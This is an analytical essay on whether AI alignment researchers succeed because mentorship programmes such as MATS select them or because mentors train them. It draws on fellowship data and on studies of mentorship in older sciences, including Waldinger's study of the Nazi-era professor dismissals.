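# Are good alignment researchers selected or developed through mentorship?

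## What does it mean to say that a researcher was selected or developed?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) divides the work into forward alignment, which uses training and design to make a system aligned, and backward alignment, which uses monitoring, hostile testing and governance in case it is not.

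Many people enter the field through short fellowships. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 such programmes, puts spending on them so far at $70 million or more, and quotes an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. Alumni of the better-known programmes tend to do well. But those programmes reject most applicants, and people picked for their promise would tend to do well even if the programme taught them nothing.

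Much of the evidence on alignment mentorship comes from MATS, a non-profit fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs selected applicants with experienced researchers. Since late 2021, 631 people have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Applicants range from undergraduates to senior engineers and policymakers, and MATS selects about 4–7% of them. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's (2026) analysis of its own selection process. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for that cohort, and MATS draws its mentors from universities, AI companies and independent research. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants in January that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension,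 which accounts for roughly 60% of all the time people spend in the fellowship. Not every fellow does alignment research in the strict sense, since the tracks now include biosecurity and founding new organisations.

A mentor supervises a fellow's project much as a doctoral adviser would, but with less time. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, often get two or three hours. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging. Mentors also differ in how closely they direct the work. When Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) surveyed the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research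 direction, about a quarter worked on an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between. About half had mentors who discussed only high-level questions, and the others had mentors who discussed implementation details. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and stalled work, so the effect of "mentorship" at MATS comes partly from a second adviser and from sharing an office with peers.

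Mentors select researchers as well as teach them. MATS first screens applicants centrally. Mentors then review those who remain, often interview them or set them work tests, and rank the ones they want. When the main programme ends, the mentor's endorsement helps decide who gets the extension. The same person therefore selects, teaches and evaluates a fellow, which is a large part of why the effects of selection and teaching are so hard to separate afterwards. Combining these roles can also interfere with the teaching. Rocket and colleagues noted that fellows may hide their problems from a mentor who will later evaluate them, and MATS kept its coaching staff out of evaluation for that reason.

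### Four routes to the same career

Suppose a fellow finishes a mentorship programme and two years later is publishing good work at a respected lab. She may already have been able and determined when she arrived. When a programme admits many people like her, part of the group's success comes from who got in and would have happened without the training. This is the selection effect, and it can come from determination as well as talent. In one MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* argues that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

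She may instead have learned from the mentorship. The training effect is the part of her later research ability that the mentorship caused. It includes craft, such as running experiments quickly, and research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing.

A third possibility is that she learned little from the mentor but benefited from sponsorship, meaning references, contacts, reputation and a line on her résumé. Fellows in the 2023 cohort reported making 4.5 professional connections on average and meeting about five potential collaborators. Sponsorship also starts before the programme does. In its selection analysis, MATS found that references from AI safety organisations carried more weight in admission than any other kind of reference. Some of what looks like promise at admission may therefore be an earlier mentor's recommendation, although a recommendation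 from someone who knows the work is also evidence of ability.

Chance also plays a part, since a research question may turn out to have a clean answer or may take up a year. Luck affects admission too. In summer 2023, acceptance rates ranged from zero for one mentor to 31% for another, so an applicant's odds depended partly on whose stream she had picked.

Alumni credit MATS with different kinds of help. On the MATS website, Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, makes a claim about skill, saying he learned alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. Two others make claims about sponsorship. Johannes Treutlein, now at Anthropic, says MATS matched him with his mentor, Evan Hubinger. Marius Hobbhahn says his company, Apollo Research, almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because a founding team needs people who already know and trust one another. All three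 may be right, but these are testimonials on a recruitment page, and even a candid alumnus cannot know what career he would have had otherwise. MATS itself describes such attributions in its alumni survey as a subjective view and not a controlled estimate.

### Two programmes with the same headline

The natural check is to compare alumni with the applicants whom the programme rejected. An invented example shows why this fails.

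Suppose a programme has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are strong. Without any training, 60% of the strong applicants and 10% of the others would go on to publish. The programme screens well and admits 100 people, 60 of them strong, but teaches them nothing. Of the 60 strong fellows 36 publish, and of the other 40 fellows 4 publish, so the alumni rate is 40%. Among the 900 rejected applicants, 24 of the 40 strong people and 86 of the other 860 publish, which is 110 in total, or about 12%. Alumni therefore publish at more than three times the rate of rejected applicants, even though the programme taught them nothing.

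A second programme picks its 100 fellows at random from the same 1,000 people. About 10 of them are strong, and 15 of the 100 would have published anyway (6 strong people and 9 others). This programme teaches well, and 40 of the fellows publish.

| | Screens well, teaches nothing | Admits at random, teaches well |
|---|---|---|
| Strong people among 100 fellows | 60 | 10 |
| Fellows who would have published anyway | 40 | 15 |
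| Fellows who publish | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected applicants who publish | about 12% | 15% |
| Published researchers among all 1,000 applicants | 150 | 175 |

The headline figure is 40% in both cases. We also can't tell which programme developed its researchers from the gap between alumni and rejected applicants, because that gap is slightly wider for the programme that did nothing, at 28 points against 25 for the other.

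A funder who doubled the first programme would add no published researchers, because the applicants yield 150 with or without it. The programme's publication rate would also fall, to at most 35% of 200 fellows, because only 40 strong applicants remain to admit. Its list of selected people may be useful to employers who cannot screen applicants themselves, but a funder could get the same list by paying for the screening alone, without the stipends. Doubling the second programme would add about 25 more published researchers, provided that it could find enough teachers of the same quality.

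The arithmetic behind this is general. Write Y₁ for the rate at which a group publishes after the programme, and Y₀ for the rate at which the same group would publish without it. Then

alumni rate − rejected rate = (Y₁ − Y₀, both for alumni) + (Y₀ for alumni − Y₀ for rejected applicants)

The first bracket is the programme's effect on the people it admitted, and the second is the selection effect. For the first programme the sum is 0 + 28, and for the second it is 25 + 0. An evaluator can observe the left-hand side, but not Y₀ for alumni, since they all attended. Following more alumni for longer would measure the left-hand side more precisely, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about how much of it is the programme's effect and how much is selection.

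Even the first bracket mixes the effect of teaching with the effect of prestige. If the second programme had taught nothing and had instead put a famous co-author's name on each fellow's paper, the table could look the same.

The effects of selection and teaching also don't simply add up, because a mentor may help able people most. Suppose that, with the same applicants, teaching raises strong people's chance of publishing from 60% to 80% and does nothing for the rest. A programme with 60 strong fellows then gains 12 published researchers, while one that admits at random gains 2. The 12 can't be divided into a share for selection and a share for teaching, since good screening alone adds nobody and teaching alone adds 2. If teaching instead raises the others' chance from 10% to 30% and does nothing for strong people, the selective programme gains 8 and the random one gains 18.

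Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the mentor. Arthur Conmy, who supervises MATS projects on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), tells applicants on the MATS website that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. Fellows who can already execute fast should gain more from a weekly hour with a mentor like him.

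Real rejected applicants are a messier comparison group than the invented ones. MATS encourages them to reapply and routinely accepts people who have applied many times, so some of the most persistent become alumni. This removes good people from the comparison group and makes MATS look more effective than it is. Others find a mentor in a rival programme, which makes MATS look less effective because the comparison group then has some training of its own. Returning applicants also get further in the process than first-timers, mostly because they pass the early stages more often, according to the MATS selection analysis. They may have improved in the meantime without MATS, or the people who reapply may have been better to begin with. The analysis recommends tracking their earlier results to find out.

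*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind. It suggests that MATS, which it counts among the most transparent of the 17, may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect," which would make it like the first programme in the table. This is a conjecture. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but that figure alone would fit the second programme equally well.

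### The missing comparison

To tell selection from development, an evaluator has to work out what the same person would have done without the mentor. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected career data on more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, but he had not yet found out how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, a version of this question that he called the "Golden Egg".

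Few participants in a mentorship programme would otherwise have done nothing. When MATS fellows were asked what they would have done in the summer of 2023 without the programme, half said independent research, 46% said independent study and 41% said a job at a technology company (they could choose more than one). Thirteen expected to have done mentored research somewhere else. Rocket and colleagues quote one fellow who would have worked with the same mentor remotely, but expected to have been much less productive. For that fellow, a study of the programme would measure the effect of attending MATS, but not the effect of having that mentor.

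These replies also show why it is not enough to test fellows before and after the program. People who spend a summer on independent research learn something too, so such a test would overstate the mentor's effect. To allow for this, the 2023 survey asked fellows to rate their gain in technical skill compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, and the average was 7.2 out of 10. This is the right comparison, but fellows had to imagine what they would have learned in that other summer.

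An easier substitute for the missing comparison is to compare applicants who fell just above and just below the admission line. The difference between them is mostly noise, so a large gap in their later careers would be hard to attribute to ability. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* recommends this design, and notes that programmes already have the scores but that most cohorts are too small to give a clear result alone. MATS would be harder to study this way because it makes offers by matching mentors' rankings with applicants' own, so there may be no single admission line. The method also measures only the programme's effect on fellows near the line. If mentors help the strongest fellows most, it will understate the effect on the rest of the cohort.

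Even if a fellow would never have become a researcher without her mentor, she adds to the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken her job. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask employers whom else they would have hired, and the audit found no programme that had published an answer.

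## Do the students of eminent scientists succeed because of their mentors?

Alignment fellowships are too new to show how a mentor's students fare over a whole career. We can study this in older sciences because researchers have linked several databases of who trained whom to the publications and prizes of hundreds of thousands of scientists. In these records, successful mentors tend to have successful students. But students and mentors choose each other, so we can't tell from this pattern alone what the mentors contributed.

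### Masters and apprentices

For her book *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. *Social stratification in science* (2024), which revisits her work, reports that ten laureates trained 30 of the 71 American laureates she studied.

Zuckerman described a search from both sides, which she called "bilateral associative selection". Eminent scientists looked for outstanding students, and ambitious students looked for the leaders of their fields. The success of these ten people's students therefore does not by itself show that the ten had a gift for making laureates. Future laureates searched for mentors long before winning their own prizes, and a student with good contacts could recognise a promising mentor who had not yet won one. Over half of the laureates had fathers who were scientists, science teachers,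 engineers or physicians, and Zuckerman thought that such families could help a young person learn early about scientists of Nobel calibre.

The mentors also encouraged the students they took to work on big, risky problems. Years later, some nominated their former students for a Nobel Prize and lobbied hard for them. A laureate's student might therefore have won because of talent, teaching or a mentor's nomination. Interviews with winners can't show how much each mattered, because they leave out people who had the same mentors and won nothing.

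Elisabeth Crawford, a historian who worked in the Nobel archives, doubted that laureates were a distinct group. She thought little more than a series of committee decisions in Sweden separated them from other leading scientists. Zuckerman agreed that many scientists without the prize were as good as those with it, but thought social processes influenced which scientists the committees considered. If so, the number of laureates a mentor has trained partly measures how well the mentor could promote their students.

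### Counting the students' students

An academic family tree that covers a whole field also includes students who never became famous. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) followed 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 to test whether mentors who trained many students had protégés who did the same. The number of students a mathematician trained correlates with other signs of success, though it doesn't measure research quality. Mathematicians who published more also trained more students, as did members of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS), an American honorary body whose members elect new ones.

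Malmgren and colleagues estimated what chance alone would produce by building artificial family trees in which students who had graduated in the same year swapped mentors at random. Students whose mentors trained fewer than three people over their careers went on to train 37% more people than expected from these trees. When a mentor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more people than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

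A mentor's fixed ability can't explain that fall, since the early and late students had the same mentors. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific mentors may spend less time training each student as their careers go on. They also suggest a selection effect, in which students who want large groups of their own may seek out these mentors early, while less ambitious students come later. A count of students is consistent with both explanations.

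In the life sciences, most researchers who want an academic career train first as doctoral students and then as postdocs. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 people who had done both, most of them neuroscientists. It counted people as having continued in academic research if they went on to train at least one person, and 60% never did. The postdoctoral mentor's record predicted whether a protégé would continue better than the graduate mentor's did. The protégé's odds of continuing were 8.9% higher for every additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade, other things being equal. Protégés also did better when their two mentors worked on dissimilar subjects and their own papers drew on both.

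Liénard and colleagues checked whether trainees' choice of postdoctoral mentor could explain their results. Moving from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one did not predict success, and neither did moving into a thriving subfield. But these checks address only the trainee's choice, and mentors also choose their trainees. Postdoctoral mentors pick from people who have finished a doctorate and often published papers, while graduate advisers have much less to go on. Postdoctoral mentors should therefore be better at selection, so their protégés would do better even if both kinds of mentor taught equally well.

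The benefit of having mentors with different expertise also looks less certain in a wider sample. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring fields. Students with several doctoral supervisors did better than those with one, but students whose supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to end up at either extreme, training many people or training nobody. Liénard and colleagues could have missed some of those who trained nobody, since everyone in their sample had already reached a postdoc.

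### The students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried harder than the others to remove selection from the comparison. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors because the ideal method, assigning equally talented students to mentors at random, could have harmed the students' careers, and they had no natural experiment to use. A natural experiment is an outside event that changes people's training for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as the Nazi dismissals of professors that the economist Fabian Waldinger studied.

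They began with the assumption that mentors with similar records and reputations attract students of similar talent. They then formed groups of mentors who were alike on 11 measures:

- field, topic expertise, gender and university rank;
- year of first publication and number of papers;
- citations, h-index (which combines output with citations) and the average impact factor of the journals they published in;
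- numbers of students and co-authors.

The mentors in a group had to match year by year on measures that change over time, from the start of their careers until one of them won a first scientific prize.

Next, Ma and colleagues compared the future winners' students with the students of the matched mentors who had not won. They included only those students of future winners who had graduated before the prize, so that the prize itself could not have attracted them. In a stricter version of the test, these students had to have graduated at least ten years before the prize.

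If the matching worked, the two sets of students were equally promising at the start, and any later difference should come from something the future winner had and the other mentors lacked. Ma and colleagues think this was skill in doing and presenting the kind of research that wins prizes. They suggest that students picked it up as tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by working beside someone. Examples include how to choose a problem, frame a question or reply to a reviewer.

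The future winners' protégés did much better in the long run, but accounts of the study give very different figures. The abstract reports a twofold to fourfold rise in the chance of success. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), an article from the business school where Uzzi teaches, says that these protégés were almost six times more likely to become "superstars", meaning prizewinners who also belong to the NAS and are among the most cited 25% of their field. The paper contains two sets of comparisons. The table shows how many times as likely each outcome was for a future winner's protégé, with 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

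| Outcome for the protégé | Raw comparison | After adjustment | Range for the adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joins the NAS | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Becomes a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

Kellogg Insight's figure is closest to the raw 5.4 for superstardom. The adjusted figures come from a regression that also controls for the protégé's citations and co-authors, the share of papers written with the mentor, the mentor's number of students and several other variables. The abstract's range falls between the raw and adjusted figures.

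The adjusted figures are more cautious estimates of what the mentor added, but they may understate the effect of good teaching. A mentor who teaches a student to do better research will probably raise the student's citations, and a regression that holds those citations fixed leaves out that part of the mentor's effect.

The paper also reports that its models explain 34–44% of the variation in protégés' success, but the models include the protégé's own citations, so this is not the share due to mentors. Adding to the models whether the mentor was a future prizewinner raised the explained share by about one percentage point. Having such a mentor could still matter a lot to the protégés who had one, but it accounts for little of the difference in success between scientists in general.

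The advantage also took about ten years after graduation to appear. Until then, the future winners' protégés had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against the others' 37. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while the value of more controversial work takes time to recognise. If alignment research is similar, judging mentors by their students' early publications could favour the wrong ones. Even the earliest MATS alumni are only about five years into their careers.

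### What the matching could have missed

The design relies on students being unable to tell the future winner from the matched colleagues. But by reading a mentor's papers, hearing them speak or talking to people in the lab, a prospective student can learn a lot that paper counts and citations don't capture. Ma and colleagues stress that the ability to do prizewinning work existed before the prize. Some students may have noticed it, probably those with the best judgement about research.

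The mentors also chose their students. A scientist who is unusually good at spotting important problems may also be good at spotting promising students, and matching mentors on their public records does not remove this advantage.

Ma and colleagues found no signs that the future winners had started with better students. The two sets of protégés got first jobs at universities of almost the same rank, with 5.1% and 5.3% in the top tier. They later supervised similar numbers of students, and their IQ scores did not differ significantly in a sample with data from Mensa.

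This makes a large gap in general ability less likely, but it is weaker evidence about research taste. The job comparison used only three broad tiers of university. Mensa admits only people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, so a sample of its members would have range restriction, meaning that differences between them would be hard to see because they all scored high.

Ma and colleagues argue that the slow start makes their result conservative, because early leads in science usually grow. But it also shows that the two sets of protégés already differed soon after graduation. The future winners' students may have learned from their mentors to take on slower and riskier problems, or they may have picked those mentors because they already liked such problems.

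Another difficulty is that, although the students trained before their mentor won a prize, many could have won their own prizes afterwards, when the mentor was in a good position to nominate them. Ma and colleagues reply that students who graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize had time to build their own reputations. Those students were 5.7 times as likely to win a prize as the comparison group, so their advantage was no smaller. This is good evidence that they weren't benefiting from a mentor's fame when they graduated, but it doesn't rule out help from a famous mentor twenty years later.

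The NAS results give some reason to take this seriously. In the same regression, having a mentor who was an NAS member was associated with about 2.1 times the odds of joining, compared with 1.4 times for having a mentor who was a future prizewinner. Members choose new members, so this could reflect sponsorship, although NAS members may also be better teachers or attract better students. NAS membership was not one of the 11 measures used for matching. Ma and colleagues also estimate that 74% of a future prizewinner's effect on a protégé's election to the NAS came through the protégé first winning a prize, so the election result does not independently confirm the result for prizes.

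Citations are harder to get by lobbying than prizes are. When papers written with the mentor were left out, the future winners' protégés were 1.8 times as likely to have high citation impact, or 2.0 times in the stricter sample. A single moderate advantage in ability could produce both the 1.8 and the 5.2 for prizes, without any help from nominations, because the same advantage looks bigger for rarer outcomes. Suppose achievement follows a bell curve in both groups, and one group is ahead by 0.6 standard deviations. Its members are then 1.9 times as likely to reach a level that a quarter of the other group reaches, and 4.2 times as likely to reach a level that only 1% of the other group reaches.

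So the citation result is probably the study's best evidence that the future winners' protégés did better research and were not just better connected. But it can't show whether they learned to do better research from their mentors.

Some mentors may even have won prizes partly because their students did well. Liénard and colleagues point out that successful trainees add to their mentor's prestige. Ma and colleagues identified the special mentors by a prize they won later, and in the stricter sample the students had at least ten years before the prize to make their mentor's ideas better known.

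### Students who leave

Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Chemistry World that she was impressed by how carefully Ma and colleagues had controlled for other explanations. She also noted that they had not considered mentees who never published or who left early. If future prizewinners lost more of their weaker students than the matched mentors did, their remaining students would look better without having learned more.

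Xing, Fan, Sinatra and colleagues (2022) studied who leaves academia in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, using data on 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each protégé, they counted how many students the same mentor had supervised within five years of the protégé's graduation. They called the top quarter big groups and the bottom quarter small groups. They treated protégés as having survived in academia if they trained at least one student within 25 years.

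Protégés from big groups were much less likely to stay in academia. In physics in 1990, 33% of those from big groups stayed, compared with 61% from small ones, according to Physics World. But among those who stayed, protégés from big groups had more citations and trained more students. In the published version of this work, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) warn that academia may lose some of its best researchers because of high dropout rates.

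The survivors' success could be due to selection after admission. Suppose that big and small groups take equally able students and teach them equally well, and that the most able students stay. If 33 out of 100 stay from the big groups and 61 out of 100 from the small ones, the big-group survivors will be more able on average because more of the less able students have left.

But attrition can't be the full explanation in every field. In chemistry and physics, though not in neuroscience, people who trained in big groups in the early 1990s were more likely to end up with more than five students of their own, even counting everyone who dropped out. Attrition can't create extra successes of this kind, so the big groups must have attracted stronger or more ambitious students, or given their students something useful, such as contacts or a chance to see how a large lab works.

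The 2022 study attributes the higher dropout rate mainly to a lack of attention. Protégés of more productive mentors were less likely to survive, and in big groups the survivors had written more papers with the mentor during training than the dropouts had. Attention may help students survive, or busy mentors may give their time to students who already look likely to succeed. Ma and colleagues matched mentors on their number of students, so group size alone shouldn't explain their result. But two mentors with equally large groups can still differ in how many weaker students they lose.

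### Leaving the mentor's topic

Ma and colleagues found that protégés did best when they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. They see this as support for their account of tacit knowledge. If mentors mainly passed on expertise in a subject, protégés should do best by staying in that subject, whereas a general skill in choosing and framing problems should carry over to new subjects. However, the paper's main regressions estimate the advantage of independence for the protégés of future prizewinners and other mentors together, so they don't test whether it was greater for the future prizewinners' protégés.

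The share of papers written with a mentor is also a poor measure of independence, because Ma and colleagues calculated it across all of the protégé's papers. Suppose two students each write five papers with their mentor. One then leaves research, so her share is 100%. The other writes 95 more papers without the mentor, so her share is 5%. The second is far more likely to win a prize, but her share is low largely because she had a long career.

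*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 500,000 mentor–protégé pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It measured how far apart each pair's topics were by how closely later papers linked their work. Long-term citations were highest when the topics were moderately far apart, and lower when they were closer or farther apart. Protégés who surpassed their mentors often started in areas that were a sideline for the mentor, then moved into topics of their own.

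In chemistry and neuroscience, protégés who kept writing papers with their mentor after the first five years also had less long-term impact. In all three fields, those who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact, possibly because they learned from these people or because the connections brought them opportunities. These regressions covered only people with careers of at least 30 years, so they can't show how many students tried to become independent early and failed.

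*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, September 2026) examined when independence seems to help. The study used 239,931 mentor–protégé pairs in the biosciences who had published together at least once, and counted papers in journals that ranked in the top 5% on three citation measures. Protégés who published in these journals during training tended to have more fellow students and to write more of their papers with their mentor. After training, both factors were associated with publishing less in these journals.

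The later differences were small. When the mentor's share of a protégé's training papers was ten percentage points higher, the protégé's chance of publishing in one of these journals in the first five years after training was about 0.1 percentage points lower. Among those who did publish there, output was about 4% lower. Protégés who kept more of their old topics and co-authors in the first three years after training published more in these journals later on.

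How often people published in these journals during training was a much better predictor of how often they did so afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.8. Zeng and colleagues say this persistence could come from selection, early advantages that build up, or the training itself, and that their observational data can't separate these explanations. They also caution against using their results to recommend smaller groups or less collaboration with mentors.

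## What happens to students when the quality of their training changes by accident or by lottery?

Ma and colleagues tried to remove the effect of selection by matching mentors, which works only if the matched mentors attracted equally good students. An outside shock makes that assumption unnecessary. Suppose a new law forces a university's best professor to leave halfway through her students' doctorates. The students chose the university while she was there, so they are probably as able as their predecessors. If they do worse than their predecessors, and students at other universities don't, the likely cause is her departure. A lottery for places also avoids the assumption, because chance alone decides who gets in.

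In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied one such shock, the Nazi government's dismissal of many professors. He followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at 33 German university departments between 1923 and 1938, and compared those who finished before the dismissals with those who finished after.

### The dismissals

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it. Many of those exempted left anyway, and another law ended the exemption in 1935.

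In 1933 and 1934, 41 of the 224 mathematicians who had the right to lecture at a German university lost their posts. Their average age was 43, compared with 50 for those who stayed. They made up 18% of the group but produced 47% of its output between 1925 and 1932, weighting each paper by its citations. John von Neumann and Richard Courant were among them.

Losses varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, in 1934 how mathematics was doing there without its Jewish influence, Hilbert answered that there was really none any more. Berlin lost 5 of its 13 professors, and 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

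Most of the vacancies stayed open for years. The government had put the dismissed chair-holders into early retirement, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary for the same chair. Most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could hardly keep supervising their students unofficially.

Even without the dismissals, students from better departments did better. In Waldinger's data, 25% of those with doctorates from the ten strongest departments became full professors, compared with 12% of those from other departments. Their work averaged 16.6 lifetime citations, compared with 5.5 for the others. But outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to write their dissertations under a leading professor, so these figures, like the success of Nobel laureates' students, can't separate the effect of training from that of selection.

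### How the dismissals give an estimate

Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average score of its professors. Each professor's score was the total number of citations to the papers he or she had published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, divided by the eight years. For example, a professor with two such papers, one cited 10 times and the other 6 times, scored (10 + 6) / 8 = 2.

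Each professor's score was fixed, so a department's average quality changed only when people joined or left. If a department's professors scored 1, 2 and 3, losing the best would lower the average from 2 to 1.5, while losing the weakest would raise it to 2.5. By this measure, quality rose in ten of the 18 departments that lost someone to dismissal.

The next step was to relate students' outcomes to the quality of the faculty when they graduated:

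outcome = a × (faculty quality) + b × (students per professor) + (sex, nationality, department and year of doctorate)

The coefficient *a* is the effect of interest. The department term removes any lasting difference between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract strong students. The year term removes anything that affected students across Germany, such as the Depression or the Nazi government's national university policies.

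But an improving department may hire better professors and attract better students at the same time. Waldinger therefore used only the changes in faculty quality that came from the dismissals. Economists call an outside event used this way an instrument. He first predicted each department's faculty quality from its dismissals, then related students' outcomes to the predicted quality.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the dismissals lowered faculty quality by two standard deviations in some departments and left it unchanged in others. (A standard deviation measures how widely values vary.) Suppose the share of students who published their dissertation in a top journal then fell by 26 percentage points more in the damaged departments than in the others. Dividing 26 by 2 gives an effect of 13 percentage points per standard deviation of faculty quality.

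Waldinger's actual estimate for this outcome was also 13 points, and the effects on long-term careers were similar in proportion.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
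| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is slightly more than half of the average. Lifetime citations were very unequal, with only 3% of students receiving more than 100, so a few highly cited students could have produced the result for average citations. The third row is a useful check because those few students could not have changed the share of students with any citations by much.

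These effects are large, but they are averages of what happened when the faculty changed. Two students in the same department at the same time could still have very different careers, and the estimates don't measure how much of that difference came from ability. We therefore can't conclude from them that half of a mathematician's success came from training.

### Could selection have come back in?

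The method works only if students in damaged and undamaged departments were on similar paths before 1933, and Waldinger reports several tests showing that they were. He also had to rule out other ways the Nazi takeover could have harmed students in the damaged departments. For instance, if committed Nazis had taken over those departments, politics might have hurt students as much as the loss of good professors. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a Progress Forum summary of his later work, reports that dismissals were uncorrelated with the number of ardent Nazis in a department.

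Persecution of students is another possible explanation, since Jewish students may have gathered in departments with many Jewish professors. The data don't include religion, so Waldinger treated every student who emigrated between 1933 and 1945 as Jewish. Leaving these students out did not change the results. Neither did measuring professors' quality by their publications up to 1938.

The dismissals also left fewer professors to teach the students who remained. Waldinger told Times Higher Education that, according to his research, higher student–teacher ratios could not explain all of the harm. He concluded that governments should concentrate doctoral training in large programmes at a few excellent universities.

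Waldinger's ratio is not enough to support that advice, because it counts all the mathematics students in a department. Only about 8% of mathematics students at the time earned a doctorate, and most became schoolteachers. A crowded lecture hall may do little harm to a doctoral student who still sees her supervisor every week. So the result does not conflict with the evidence that students of busy mentors are more likely to leave academia, and a funder can't use it to work out how many fellows a good mentor can take.

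Students who changed university could also have reintroduced selection. German students moved about once on average, and about 30% moved at least twice. After 1933 a strong student at Göttingen could have gone to Hamburg or Munich, neither of which had lost anyone. If the best students did this, some of the decline in Göttingen's results came from a change in who studied there. In some versions of the analysis, Waldinger controlled for the father's occupation. This would account for a change in students' social background, but not necessarily in their mathematical ability.

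Students usually spent about three years on a dissertation, so most of those who graduated in 1934 or 1935 were well into their work when the professors left. Moving would have been hard, which makes selection less of a worry for this group. But they also lost people they were working with, and that disruption may be worse than having had weaker professors all along. Most of those who graduated in 1937 or 1938 started their dissertations after the dismissals, so they suffered less disruption but had more chance to choose another department.

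The data also leave out anyone who never finished. The estimate would be too low if weaker students in damaged departments dropped out, and too high if stronger ones dropped out or left the country.

The evidence is also weaker than it would be from 690 independent cases, because students in the same department experienced the same dismissals. Only 18 departments lost a professor, and Göttingen and Berlin together account for 15 of the 41 dismissals. Even so, this is better evidence that training matters than any comparison of famous mentors' students, because neither the students nor the professors chose the dismissals that separated them.

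*Fast Track or Failure*, by Van Ours and Ridder, examined completion and dropout among economics graduate students at three Dutch universities and reached a different answer. Students whose supervisors were productive researchers were more likely to finish, but this seemed to be because those supervisors attracted and selected better students. It found no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor made any difference in itself.

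The two results can both be right, because finishing a doctorate and doing good research are different outcomes. A good supervisor may improve a dissertation that the student would have finished anyway. Van Ours and Ridder also compared individual supervisors, while Waldinger compared whole departments. Van Ours and Ridder's result is a reason not to assume that every advantage of a productive mentor's students comes from the mentor.

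### What did the students lose?

Waldinger's measure gives every professor in a department equal weight and does not link students' outcomes to the quality of their own supervisors. A student at Göttingen in 1933 might have lost a supervisor, a lecturer, or someone who asked good questions in seminars, and these losses may not have mattered equally. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) found that a minority of advisers did most of the advising at eight highly selective economics programmes. If German mathematics was similar, losing one busy adviser could have hurt students far more than the change in the department's average quality would suggest.

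The estimates also combine the effects of training and sponsorship. Waldinger expects a better university to give students both skills and contacts. Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, a feature based on an interview with him, lists personal contacts among the things the students missed.

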